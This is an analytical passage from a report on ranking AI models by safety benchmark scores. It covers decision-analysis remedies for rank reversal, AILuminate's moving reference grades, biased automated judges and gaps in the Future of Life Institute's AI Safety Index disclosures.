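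The change of format also affected the two models differently, but neither model's lead is clear on its own. Opus led GPT-5.2 when the models answered about 500 multiple-choice questions directly, so GPT-5.2's lead on the smaller set of 70 may be due to which questions that set contained.

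## Which remedies from decision analysis carry over to AI safety scores

Larger samples and repeated runs help with reversals caused by chance, but not with those caused by the arithmetic that combines the scores. Most remedies that decision analysts have developed for the second kind need only a table of scores, so testers can apply them directly to AI models.

### Fixed scales

If each model's score depends only on its own results, adding a model cannot change the order of the others. In AHP, a decision-maker can achieve this with absolute measurement, comparing levels of performance instead of models. For a harmful-response rate, the levels might be under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20% and over 20%. The decision-maker compares the levels in pairs once to give each a value, and every model then gets the value of its level. But a model with a rate of 6% scores the same as one with 19%.

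SPOTIS is a ranking method based on distances. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, choose a lower bound, an upper bound and an ideal value for each criterion without reference to the alternatives' scores. The alternative with the smallest weighted distance from the ideal ranks first:

distance = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − idealⱼ| / (upper boundⱼ − lower boundⱼ)

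In their example, four alternatives have distances of 0.199, 0.371, 0.306 and 0.749. Removing the second leaves the other three distances unchanged. A fifth alternative added at a distance of 0.357 ranks third, and the order of the others stays the same.

When every criterion is a share of safe responses, the bounds are 0 and 1 and the ideal is 1. A model's distance from the ideal is then 1 minus its weighted average, so SPOTIS ranks the models exactly as a weighted average does. Leaderboards that average absolute scores, such as HELM Safety, already use this remedy in effect.

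TOPSIS needs two changes, because a new alternative can affect both the normalisers and the ideal and anti-ideal. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviews several versions that set these in advance. In one, García-Cascales and Lamata add two fictitious alternatives, one with the best scores and one with the worst. A safety leaderboard could similarly add an imaginary model that passes every test and one that fails every test.

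Fixed bounds are easy to choose for rates but harder for other measures, such as the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a model, which has no natural maximum. Dezert and colleagues suggest asking experts for the bounds and then checking how much the ranking depends on them. Costa and colleagues point out that if a new alternative falls outside the bounds, the analyst must either discard it or move the bounds, and moving them can cause rank reversal again.

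A fixed scale also doesn't make a point on one test worth the same as a point on another. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores are the share of a model's responses that are acceptable, but one kind is the correlation between the model's judgements and people's, rescaled from its usual range of −1 to 1. A model whose judgements are unrelated to people's therefore gets 0.5 on a correlation test, while a model that never gives an acceptable response gets 0 on a test that measures the acceptable share. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which compares ten AI systems using indicators from different published sources, also notes that normalising scores does not make the procedures behind them equivalent.

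### Why the ideal mode is only a partial remedy

In Saaty's "ideal" mode of AHP, the analyst divides each score by the best score on that criterion, as Belton and Gear proposed. A new model can therefore reverse the order of existing models only if it beats the best existing score on at least one criterion.

How much a new record score matters for AI models depends on how the analyst expresses the scores. In the HELM Safety results that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the best score on each benchmark is between 0.98 and 1.00. The maximum is 1.00, so a new record could raise the best score, which is used as the divisor, by only about 2%.

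Harm rates can change much more in relative terms. A common way to convert them is to divide the lowest rate on the list by each model's rate, so the best model gets 1. In this invented example, the two criteria have equal weight.

| Model | Harmful responses | Successful injections | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| B | 8% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
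| C | 1% | 30% | – | 0.63 |

Adding model C lowers the best harmful-response rate from 4% to 1%. A's and B's scores on that criterion are therefore divided by four, which shrinks A's advantage and puts B ahead overall. Such large proportional drops are likely when harm rates are near zero, so an analyst who uses the ideal mode should apply it to safe-response rates or fix the best value in advance.

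### Weighted products and rates of zero

A weighted product is less prone to rank reversal when models are added to the comparison, but a zero on a single criterion can determine the whole score, regardless of the other results. Zeros are common in safety testing, as the InjecAgent results showed.

Suppose Model A has harm rates of 0% and 40% on two tests, while Model B has 5% on both. If the analyst multiplies each model's harm rates and ranks the lowest product first, A wins because its product is zero, and it would still win if its harm rate on the second test were 100%.

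Adding a small constant to every rate avoids the zero, but which system ranks first then depends on the constant. A ranks first if the constant is below about 0.8 percentage points, and B does if it is higher. A measured rate of zero may also not be a true zero, since Li and colleagues' interval for a model with no failures on InjecAgent extended up to 7%.

Multiplying safe-response rates is usually better. A then scores 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 and B scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. A zero now occurs only when a model fails every time, and a buyer may well want such a failure to reduce the whole score to zero. However, large relative improvements barely change the score. Cutting a harm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the safe-response rate only from 0.990 to 0.999.

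### Swing weights

None of these methods determines what the weights should be. If the analyst asks how important needless refusal is, people can't give a clear answer unless they know how much the models differ on it. With swing weighting, the analyst instead asks how much it would matter to move from the worst score to the best on each criterion. The most valuable move gets 100 points, and people rate the others relative to it.

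The HELM Safety scores show why the range matters. The last column gives each benchmark's share of the total change in a plain average when every score moves from worst to best.

| Benchmark | Worst of six models | Best of six models | Share of the total swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.98 | 72.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 1.00 | 10% |
| BBQ | 0.93 | 0.99 | 7.5% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5% |
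| XSTest | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |

In a plain average, going from worst to best on HarmBench therefore counts 14.5 times as much as going from worst to best on XSTest, which tests for needless refusal. That ratio may be right, but few people who choose equal weights are likely to intend it.

To use swing weights, the analyst divides each criterion's points by the range of scores on that criterion, which is 0.58 for HarmBench and 0.04 for XSTest. If a buyer gives HarmBench 100 points and XSTest 50, an improvement of 0.01 is worth 1.7 points on HarmBench (100/58) and 12.5 points on XSTest (50/4).

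If the buyer considers all five swings equally valuable, the six models stay in the same order as in the plain average. GPT-5 leads with 0.78, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.71. But Gemini overtakes GPT-5 once XSTest has about 30% of the swing weight and the other benchmarks share the rest equally. In a weighted average of the raw scores, XSTest would need about 82% of the weight for this to happen.

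Swing weights do not prevent reversal by themselves. If a new model scores 0.20 on HarmBench, widening the range, and the analyst keeps the same points for that range, differences on HarmBench count for less, as they do under min-max scaling. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the value of 0.01 on each criterion once and keeping it, or by asking the buyer again about the new range. Heavy weights on narrow ranges also magnify sampling error, because a few prompts can decide the order.

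Some analysts avoid these questions by calculating weights from the scores. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) ranked language-processing models under 15 schemes, combining five ranking procedures with three sets of weights, two of which they calculated from the models' scores. One of these two, CRITIC, gives more weight to tests whose scores vary widely between models and correlate weakly with scores on other tests.

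Such weights change when a new model joins, so they can cause rank reversal even on a fixed scale. They also don't represent anyone's priorities. A test of whether models help with weapons does not become less important because most models now pass it. Comparing several schemes is still a useful check. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found only a small group of models that did consistently well across schemes, tasks and samples of datasets.

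### Partial orders

An analyst who cannot justify particular weights can rank one model above another only when the first dominates the second, meaning it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The result is a partial order, which leaves the other pairs unranked. Adding a model or choosing different positive weights does not change how two existing models compare in this order.

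Dominance ranks only 5 of the 15 pairs of models in the HELM Safety results. GPT-5 ranks above Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1; Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks above DeepSeek-R1; and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above Grok 4.

Some of the gaps seem too small to matter. Claude leads Llama by 0.26 on HarmBench and is at least as good on three other benchmarks, but Llama's lead of 0.01 on XSTest leaves the pair unranked. If the analyst ignores differences of 0.01, the number of ranked pairs rises to nine. The analyst should set this tolerance in advance and check the results for contradictions, because several ignored differences can add up to one that exceeds the tolerance.

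Adding a criterion can also make it impossible to rank two systems that were ranked before, as happened when R-Judge was added to two other agent benchmarks. A noisy or irrelevant benchmark can therefore remove many of the comparisons in a partial order.

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, applied the idea to machine learning, though not to safety. They compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight tasks, by speed and final performance. For each task, one algorithm ranked above another only if it was better on one measure and no worse on the other. They calculated which partial order was most typical of the eight and which was the greatest outlier. The outlier came from training a model on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two improved versions of itself. Safety testers could use the same method to find a benchmark whose results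 differ sharply from the rest and investigate why.

Testers can also treat each test setting, or way of running the questions, as a criterion. On Gringras's sycophancy test, seven of the ten pairs of models keep the same order in all four settings. Two of those seven pairs are less than 1 point apart in at least one setting, so a new sample of questions might change their order.

### The share of weightings that each model wins

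Partial orders leave a pair of models unranked whether one wins under almost all weights or only half of them. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, distinguishes these cases by drawing many sets of weights, ranking the alternatives under each and counting the results. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that this shows which weights would justify putting each alternative first.

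The rank acceptability index is the share of weightings that put an alternative in a given place, and the pairwise winning index is the share under which one alternative ranks above another. When nothing is known about the right weights, the analyst can treat every combination as equally likely. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses both indices to rank countries by their AI development.

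The pairwise index for two models and three benchmarks can be calculated without simulation. In Wang and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude 3 Haiku by 0.34 on R-Judge and trails it by 0.01 on InjecAgent and 0.20 on AgentHarm. The possible weightings form a triangle, and at each corner one benchmark has all the weight.

1. DeepSeek leads at the R-Judge corner, and Haiku leads at the other two.
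2. On the side between R-Judge and InjecAgent, the models tie when R-Judge has 0.01/0.35, or 3%, of the weight. DeepSeek leads on the other 97% of that side.
3. On the side between R-Judge and AgentHarm, they tie when R-Judge has 0.20/0.54, or 37%. DeepSeek leads on the other 63%.
4. A straight line joins the two ties and cuts off a smaller triangle at the R-Judge corner. The two triangles share that corner's angle, so the smaller one's share of the area is the product of the two shares of the sides:

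(0.34 / 0.35) × (0.34 / 0.54) = 0.61

DeepSeek therefore leads under 61% of weightings if all weightings are equally likely. The 61% is a share of the weightings, not the probability that DeepSeek is safer.

The figure also depends on the scale. If the analyst rescales R-Judge so that guessing scores 0, DeepSeek's share rises to 76%.

DeepSeek's share depends even more on which weightings the analyst allows. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes how to restrict the weights to those that fit a decision-maker's stated preferences. If a buyer says only that AgentHarm matters at least as much as R-Judge, DeepSeek's share falls from 61% to 23%. One rough statement of priorities can thus matter more than thousands of random draws, so an analyst should ask for one before assuming that nothing is known about the weights.

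Ranking models by the share of weightings that put them first can also bring back the rank reversals that fixed scales prevent. Suppose a near copy of DeepSeek is added, slightly better on some benchmarks and slightly worse on others, and the two split DeepSeek's 61% evenly, with 30.5% each. Haiku would then have the largest share, 39%, although DeepSeek would still beat it under 61% of weightings. The pairwise index avoids this because it depends only on the two models compared.

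Deniz and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to AI safety. They scored more than 120 models in nine areas, including jailbreak resistance, privacy and needless refusal, then reranked them under six user profiles with different priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier changed with the weights. A buyer can therefore trust such a ranking more for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing a single model.

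### Classes and vetoes

A buyer who needs a shortlist may not need a ranking. In ELECTRE TRI, the analyst sorts alternatives into classes by comparing each one with fixed boundaries. An alternative enters a class if the criteria on which it meets the boundary carry enough of the total weight and no criterion triggers a veto. The analyst never compares the alternatives with each other, which avoids the final ranking stage that caused most of the reversals in ELECTRE II.

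The example below reuses Models P, Q, R and S from the invented decision matrix, with equal weights. A model must meet at least two of the three limits to be acceptable. An injection rate of 30% or more triggers the veto.

| Model | Harmful responses (limit 15%) | Injection (limit 20%) | Severity (limit 2.0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 30% | 1.0 | Not acceptable: veto |
| Q | 10% | 10% | 2.0 | Acceptable |
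| R | 20% | 40% | 1.5 | Not acceptable |
| S | 40% | 60% | 3.0 | Not acceptable |

P ranked first in the equally weighted sum because its low harmful-response rate and severity offset its poor resistance to injection. The veto prevents that offset, no matter which other models are on the list.

Costa and colleagues add a similar veto to TOPSIS. They first remove any alternative that falls below a minimum on any criterion, then cap scores at a desired level so that exceeding it brings no further benefit. A buyer of AI models could use this to require a very low rate of help with weapons without rewarding further reductions. Costa and colleagues tested the method only on three small made-up examples.

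Thresholds can put nearly identical models in different classes. A model with a harmful-response rate of 14.9% passes the limit above, and one with 15.1% fails. Larger samples don't fully solve this, because a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time however many prompts the tester uses. Publishing the rate and its margin of error beside the class at least shows which results are borderline.

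### AILuminate grades against a moving reference

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts AI systems into five grades by the share of their responses that violate its standard, but only the top grade has a fixed threshold (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
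| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

The reference is the higher violation rate of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues expect this rate to fall over time. On its results page, MLCommons describes a "Good" grade as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art.

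A new accessible model can therefore change the grades of systems that have not changed. Suppose the two best accessible models have violation rates of 3% and 4%, so the reference is 4%. Two larger systems with rates of 4.2% and 5% get "Good". If a new accessible model scores 1.5%, the reference falls to 3%. The system at 4.2% is now at 1.4 times the reference and keeps its grade, but the system at 5% is at 1.67 times and drops to "Fair".

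The order of two systems cannot reverse in this way, because the same reference applies to both and a lower violation rate never gets a worse grade. A moving reference also keeps pressure on developers to improve as the field advances. But a buyer cannot compare grades from different releases without knowing the reference rate for each release.

The overall grade has no veto, because it pools the responses across all 12 hazards. If each hazard had the same number of prompts, a system that violated the standard in 12% of responses about weapons and never elsewhere would have an overall violation rate of 1%. With a reference rate of 2%, its overall grade would be "Very Good". The weapons grade could reveal the problem, so a buyer should check the hazard grades too.

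*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grade bands to test resistance to jailbreaks. The reference for grading responses to both ordinary prompts and attacks is the second-best accessible system on ordinary prompts. This keeps the reference fixed within the release, but it comes from the tested systems, so a different selection of systems could have produced a different reference. Only three of the eight systems were accessible, a class that now includes models of up to 31 billion parameters.

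### What these methods cannot correct

Dividing by a reference does not remove scoring errors either. Ghosh and colleagues note that their automated evaluator often flags safe responses as violations, but argue that this affects grades less because the reference system's score has the same bias. This works well if the errors multiply every system's rate by the same factor, but false alarms add to the rate, so division does not cancel them.

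Suppose a system's true violation rate is 4% and the reference system's is 1%. The system's rate is four times the reference rate, so its correct grade is "Poor". If the evaluator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates are 5.5% and 2.9%. The ratio falls to 1.9 and the grade rises to "Fair". With the same evaluator, a system that never violated the standard would have a measured rate of 2%, far too high for "Excellent".

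An evaluator that makes different errors on different models is worse, because it can make a wrong ranking look certain. Suppose the judge from the earlier invented example, which misses half of Model B's harmful responses but few of Model A's, scores three benchmarks and has these error rates on all three.

| Benchmark | A, true rate | B, true rate | A, measured | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
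| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 17% | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 9.0% | 7.8% |

A is safer than B on all three benchmarks, but B has the lower measured rate on each. B therefore dominates A in the measured scores and ranks above it under every weighting. Fixed scales and swing weights would not correct the ranking, because they use the same wrong measurements.

SMAA is a partial exception because the analyst can draw the scores at random as well as the weights. An analyst who knows how uncertain the judge's error rates are for each model could include that uncertainty in the result, but the error rates have to come from human labels.

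Those labels have limits. To calibrate their evaluator, Maple and colleagues collected 859 labelled responses from 12 systems. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on whether a response was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88. They agreed less on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) or helped someone carry it out (0.63). One person labelled the rest. The average of about 72 responses per system is enough to detect a large general bias, but probably too few to measure how the evaluator's errors differ between systems.

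Accurate scoring isn't enough if the benchmark tests the wrong thing. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a combined score from existing safety tests with a test that generates new attacks. The two rankings were almost unrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.016), and models moved about seven places on average. A stable way of combining the existing tests would produce the same ranking each time, but that ranking would not predict how models did against the new attacks. The comparison alone does not show which ranking better reflects safety in real use.

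*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* proposes two conditions for a safety benchmark to be useful in decisions. It should clearly identify whether a response is safe or harmful, and its scores and rankings should be consistent with those of other benchmarks covering similar risks. Both checks are sensible, but two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw. A stronger test of validity would compare benchmark results with how the models behave where a buyer plans to use them.

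The table below shows how each remedy handles each cause of reversal. "Prevents" means the cause can no longer reverse the reported order, and "reveals" means the analyst can see the effect but must still decide what to do about it.

| Remedy | Another model joins | Weights or criteria change | Judge is biased | Test settings change | Benchmark is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | Prevents | No help | No help | No help | No help |
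| Ideal mode | Prevents unless the newcomer sets a record | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Weighted product | Prevents | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Swing weights | Prevents if the value of a point stays fixed | Reveals what the weights imply | No help | No help | No help |
| Partial order | Prevents | Prevents for weights; new criteria can unsettle pairs | No help | Reveals if testers try several settings | No help |
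| SMAA, pairwise shares | Prevents | Reveals | No help without human labels | No help | No help |
| Fixed classes with a veto | Prevents | Limits what other scores can offset | No help | No help | No help |
| Human labels for each model | No help | No help | Reveals, and allows a correction | No help | No help |
| Validation against real use | No help | No help | Can reveal | Can reveal | Reveals |

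## What published safety comparisons report and leave out

A buyer can check whether a safety ranking is stable only if the publisher explains how it produced the ranking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index reprints eight models' scores from four public leaderboards and grades nine companies on their safety practices.

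### Four leaderboards

Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 on two of the leaderboards and trails it on the other two.

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Safer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks, including HarmBench and BBQ | 0.96 | 0.97 | GPT-5.5 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Refusal of requests that regulations or company policies prohibit | 0.86 | 0.93 | GPT-5.5 |
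| TrustLLM | Six qualities, including truthfulness and privacy | 0.62 | 0.58 | Opus 4.7 |
| CAIS dashboard | Six tests of risky behaviour (lower is safer) | 34.8 | 42.3 | Opus 4.7 |

The next table lists what the institute tells readers about each set of scores.

| | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench 2024 | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date retrieved (2026) | 31 May | 31 May | 14 May | 15 May |
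| Scorer | Answer key for BBQ, two judges for the rest | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Grading prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Test settings | No | No | No | No |
| Number of test items | No | 5,694 | No | For some tests |
| Margin of error | No | No | No | No |
| Weights | Equal | Mean over all tests | Equal | Equal |

The institute does not state that the weights are equal, but readers can work this out from the scores. All four leaderboards average absolute scores, so a new model cannot reverse the order of two existing ones. Readers cannot check for a biased judge or for settings that favour one model. HELM Safety's designers documented their procedure, which provides some of the missing details. But the institute identifies the benchmark only as version 1.0, from 2024, so it is unclear which later release the 2026 scores came from.

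GPT-5.5's lead on HELM Safety, about 0.012 before rounding, is too small to mean much. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and makes up a fifth of the score, so six changed verdicts on it would close the gap. One of the two judges, GPT-4o, also comes from GPT-5.5's developer.

On the CAIS dashboard, where lower scores count as safer, Opus and GPT-5.5 are each ahead on three of the six tests. Nearly all of Opus's overall lead comes from one virology test, on which it scores 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 84.0. Without that test, Opus averages 33.3 and GPT-5.5 averages 33.9. CAIS describes the virology score as the rate at which models refuse dangerous queries, which would make a higher score safer, but the figures are probably the share of queries that models answered. If they really are refusal rates, correcting the direction would put GPT-5.5 ahead, with an average of about 31 to Opus's 37.

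### Missing and impossible scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its score of 0.00 on BBQ. Guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33, so a zero probably means that the scoring rule could not parse Gemini's answers. Leaving out an invalid result is reasonable, but it means that Gemini's average covers four benchmarks while the other models' averages cover five. Mistral Large's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below the guessing rate.

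| Treatment of BBQ | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 | Mistral Large | Gemini's rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out for Gemini only (published) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 4 (tied) |
| Counted for every model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Left out for every model | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 6 |

Leaving BBQ out for every model also reverses GLM and Mistral.

Qwen 3.6 Max has no result for one of the six CAIS tests, so its average of 56.3 covers only five. The other models' scores on the missing test range from 41.5 to 90.9. A score in that range would give Qwen an average between 53.9 and 62.1, which could place it ahead of GLM (54.5) or behind DeepSeek (60.2).

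The AIR-Bench table also contains an error. Gemini's overall score is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85, and a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. The overall score puts Gemini just behind DeepSeek's 0.78, but the area scores would put it ahead.

### Grades for companies

The index rates companies. In the 2026 edition, seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as governance and information sharing. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that reviewer covered. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six results.

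Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, the four leaderboards would make up about 7% of a company's overall score. Meta ranks fourth although its model, Muse Spark, has no score on any of the four. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform.

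The letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. Each grade has a minimum score, which is 2.3 for a C+. When OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, its grade in the scorecard dropped from C+ to C. The text of the same report still gives it a C+.

### Why Meta overtook xAI

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* appeared in December 2025. The table also includes the scores from the summer 2025 edition.

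| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The top three companies kept their order throughout. Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions, and 5 of the 28 pairs among them reversed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.64. The companies in each reversed pair had scored within 0.19 points of each other in the winter edition.

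The largest of these reversals was between Meta and xAI. xAI led by 0.07 in winter, and Meta led by 0.67 the following summer. The last column below converts the letter grades to numbers (a D is 1.0 and an F is 0) and shows how far each domain moved the gap in Meta's favour.

| Domain | Meta, winter to summer | xAI, winter to summer | Change in Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | D to D− | +0.6 |
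| Current harms | D+ to D− | F to F | −0.6 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to C− | D+ to D | +0.7 |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | 0 |
| Governance | D to D+ | D to F | +1.3 |
| Information sharing | D− to D+ | C to D | +1.6 |

The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain between these editions, one on safety incidents and one on military use. They cannot explain the reversal, because current harms was the only domain in which xAI gained on Meta. Different domain weights cannot explain it either. By summer, Meta's grade was at least as good as xAI's in every domain, so Meta would lead under any positive weights.

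Changes in what the companies disclosed are a better explanation. Information sharing scores contributed most to the change in the gap, and one indicator in that category is whether a company answers the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, while xAI did the opposite. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework and ran more evaluations, so some of its rise reflects changes in its safety practices. Reviewers may also have become stricter or changed their own weights, which nobody outside the panel can check. Six of the seven reviewers had also graded the previous edition, so new reviewers are unlikely to account for most of the change.

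DeepSeek's rise from 0.37 to 1.02 and fall back to 0.47 is harder to explain. Information sharing had six indicators in the first 2025 edition and ten in the second, so part of the rise may come from the change in indicators.

### Developers' own comparisons

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, limits and risks. The Future of Life Institute uses these cards as evidence but cannot verify them, so it has to assume they are truthful. Its reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

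If a card compares the developer's model with rivals, a buyer should check whether the developer tested every model with the same prompts, settings and judge, or copied the rivals' scores from the rivals' own cards.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing each safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. Li and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards for new benchmarks of AI agents. Of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed, only one explicitly measures needless refusal, and none is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when the same task is reworded.

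Li, Fan and Zhuang's GRID card is a template for recording the test settings beside the score. They argue that "A is safer than B" describes both the models and the test software, so nobody can reproduce the claim without knowing both. They call the card a starting point that is not ready for regulators, and they concede that companies can game it. On XSTest, for example, a company could try all 48 settings, choose one that ranks its model first and still fill in the card truthfully.

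Committing to the settings in advance would make this harder. Li, Fan and Zhuang did so for their own tests, but chose which pairs of models to highlight after seeing the results.

They also define a measure for buyers who use a pass mark. If a model passes under a share p of n settings, the share of pairs of settings that give opposite verdicts is

2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

A model that passes under 12 of 48 settings has a value of 38%, which means that two testers who each picked a setting at random would disagree 38% of the time about whether it passes.

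### Cost and secrecy

Testing many settings is expensive. Li, Fan and Zhuang needed roughly 520,000 answers to test three small models (1,764 runs of about 295 questions each). Tests of large models that use tools would cost far more per answer.

A much smaller check can still reveal an unstable order. When Li, Fan and Zhuang kept only two prompt templates and two ways of reading the answer, which takes 54 runs, at least one pair of models still reversed on four of the five benchmarks. Four settings are too few to show how often a pair reverses, but they are enough to warn a buyer that the order can change. Testers could offset some of the extra work by using fewer questions. On TruthfulQA, dropping a fifth of the questions did not reverse any models under these four settings.

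Even a fully disclosed test may not be repeatable. Wang and colleagues published their logs and analysis code but warn that new runs depend on companies' online services, whose exact versions outsiders cannot always hold constant. Others can still repeat the scoring using saved responses.

Publishers have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train models on them. This does not justify leaving out the number of questions, the settings, the weights or the margin of error, because none of these reveals a question. Publishers could also release each model's result on every question, identifying the questions only by number, so that others could compare models question by question. Independent auditors could check the questions and grading prompt in private. The Future of Life Institute could publish the spread of its reviewers' grades without naming the reviewers.

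### Rewriting "model A is safer than model B"

AIR-Bench measures how often models refuse prohibited requests. If a company cites it to claim that GPT-5.5 is safer than Claude Opus 4.7, the company should instead say that GPT-5.5 refuses these requests more often.

The gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points if the 5,694 requests are independent. Requests in the same risk category may get similar responses, but even if each of the 314 categories provided only one independent result, the margin would be about 4.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

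GPT-5.5 also scores higher in all four risk areas, so reweighting them would not reverse the order. General caution is not an obvious explanation, because both models score 0.94 on XSTest, which tests for needless refusal. Whether the scorer makes the same errors on both models remains unknown, and the mistake in Gemini's row is a reason to check the figures against the original leaderboard. If they are correct, the evidence supports this claim:

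In AIR-Bench 2024 results retrieved on 31 May 2026, GPT-5.5 refused 93% of 5,694 prohibited requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 86%. The difference is larger than the likely sampling error, and GPT-5.5 scored higher in all four risk areas. The source does not give the test settings or the scorer's error rates for each model. Opus 4.7 scored better than GPT-5.5 on two other safety leaderboards, TrustLLM and the CAIS dashboard.
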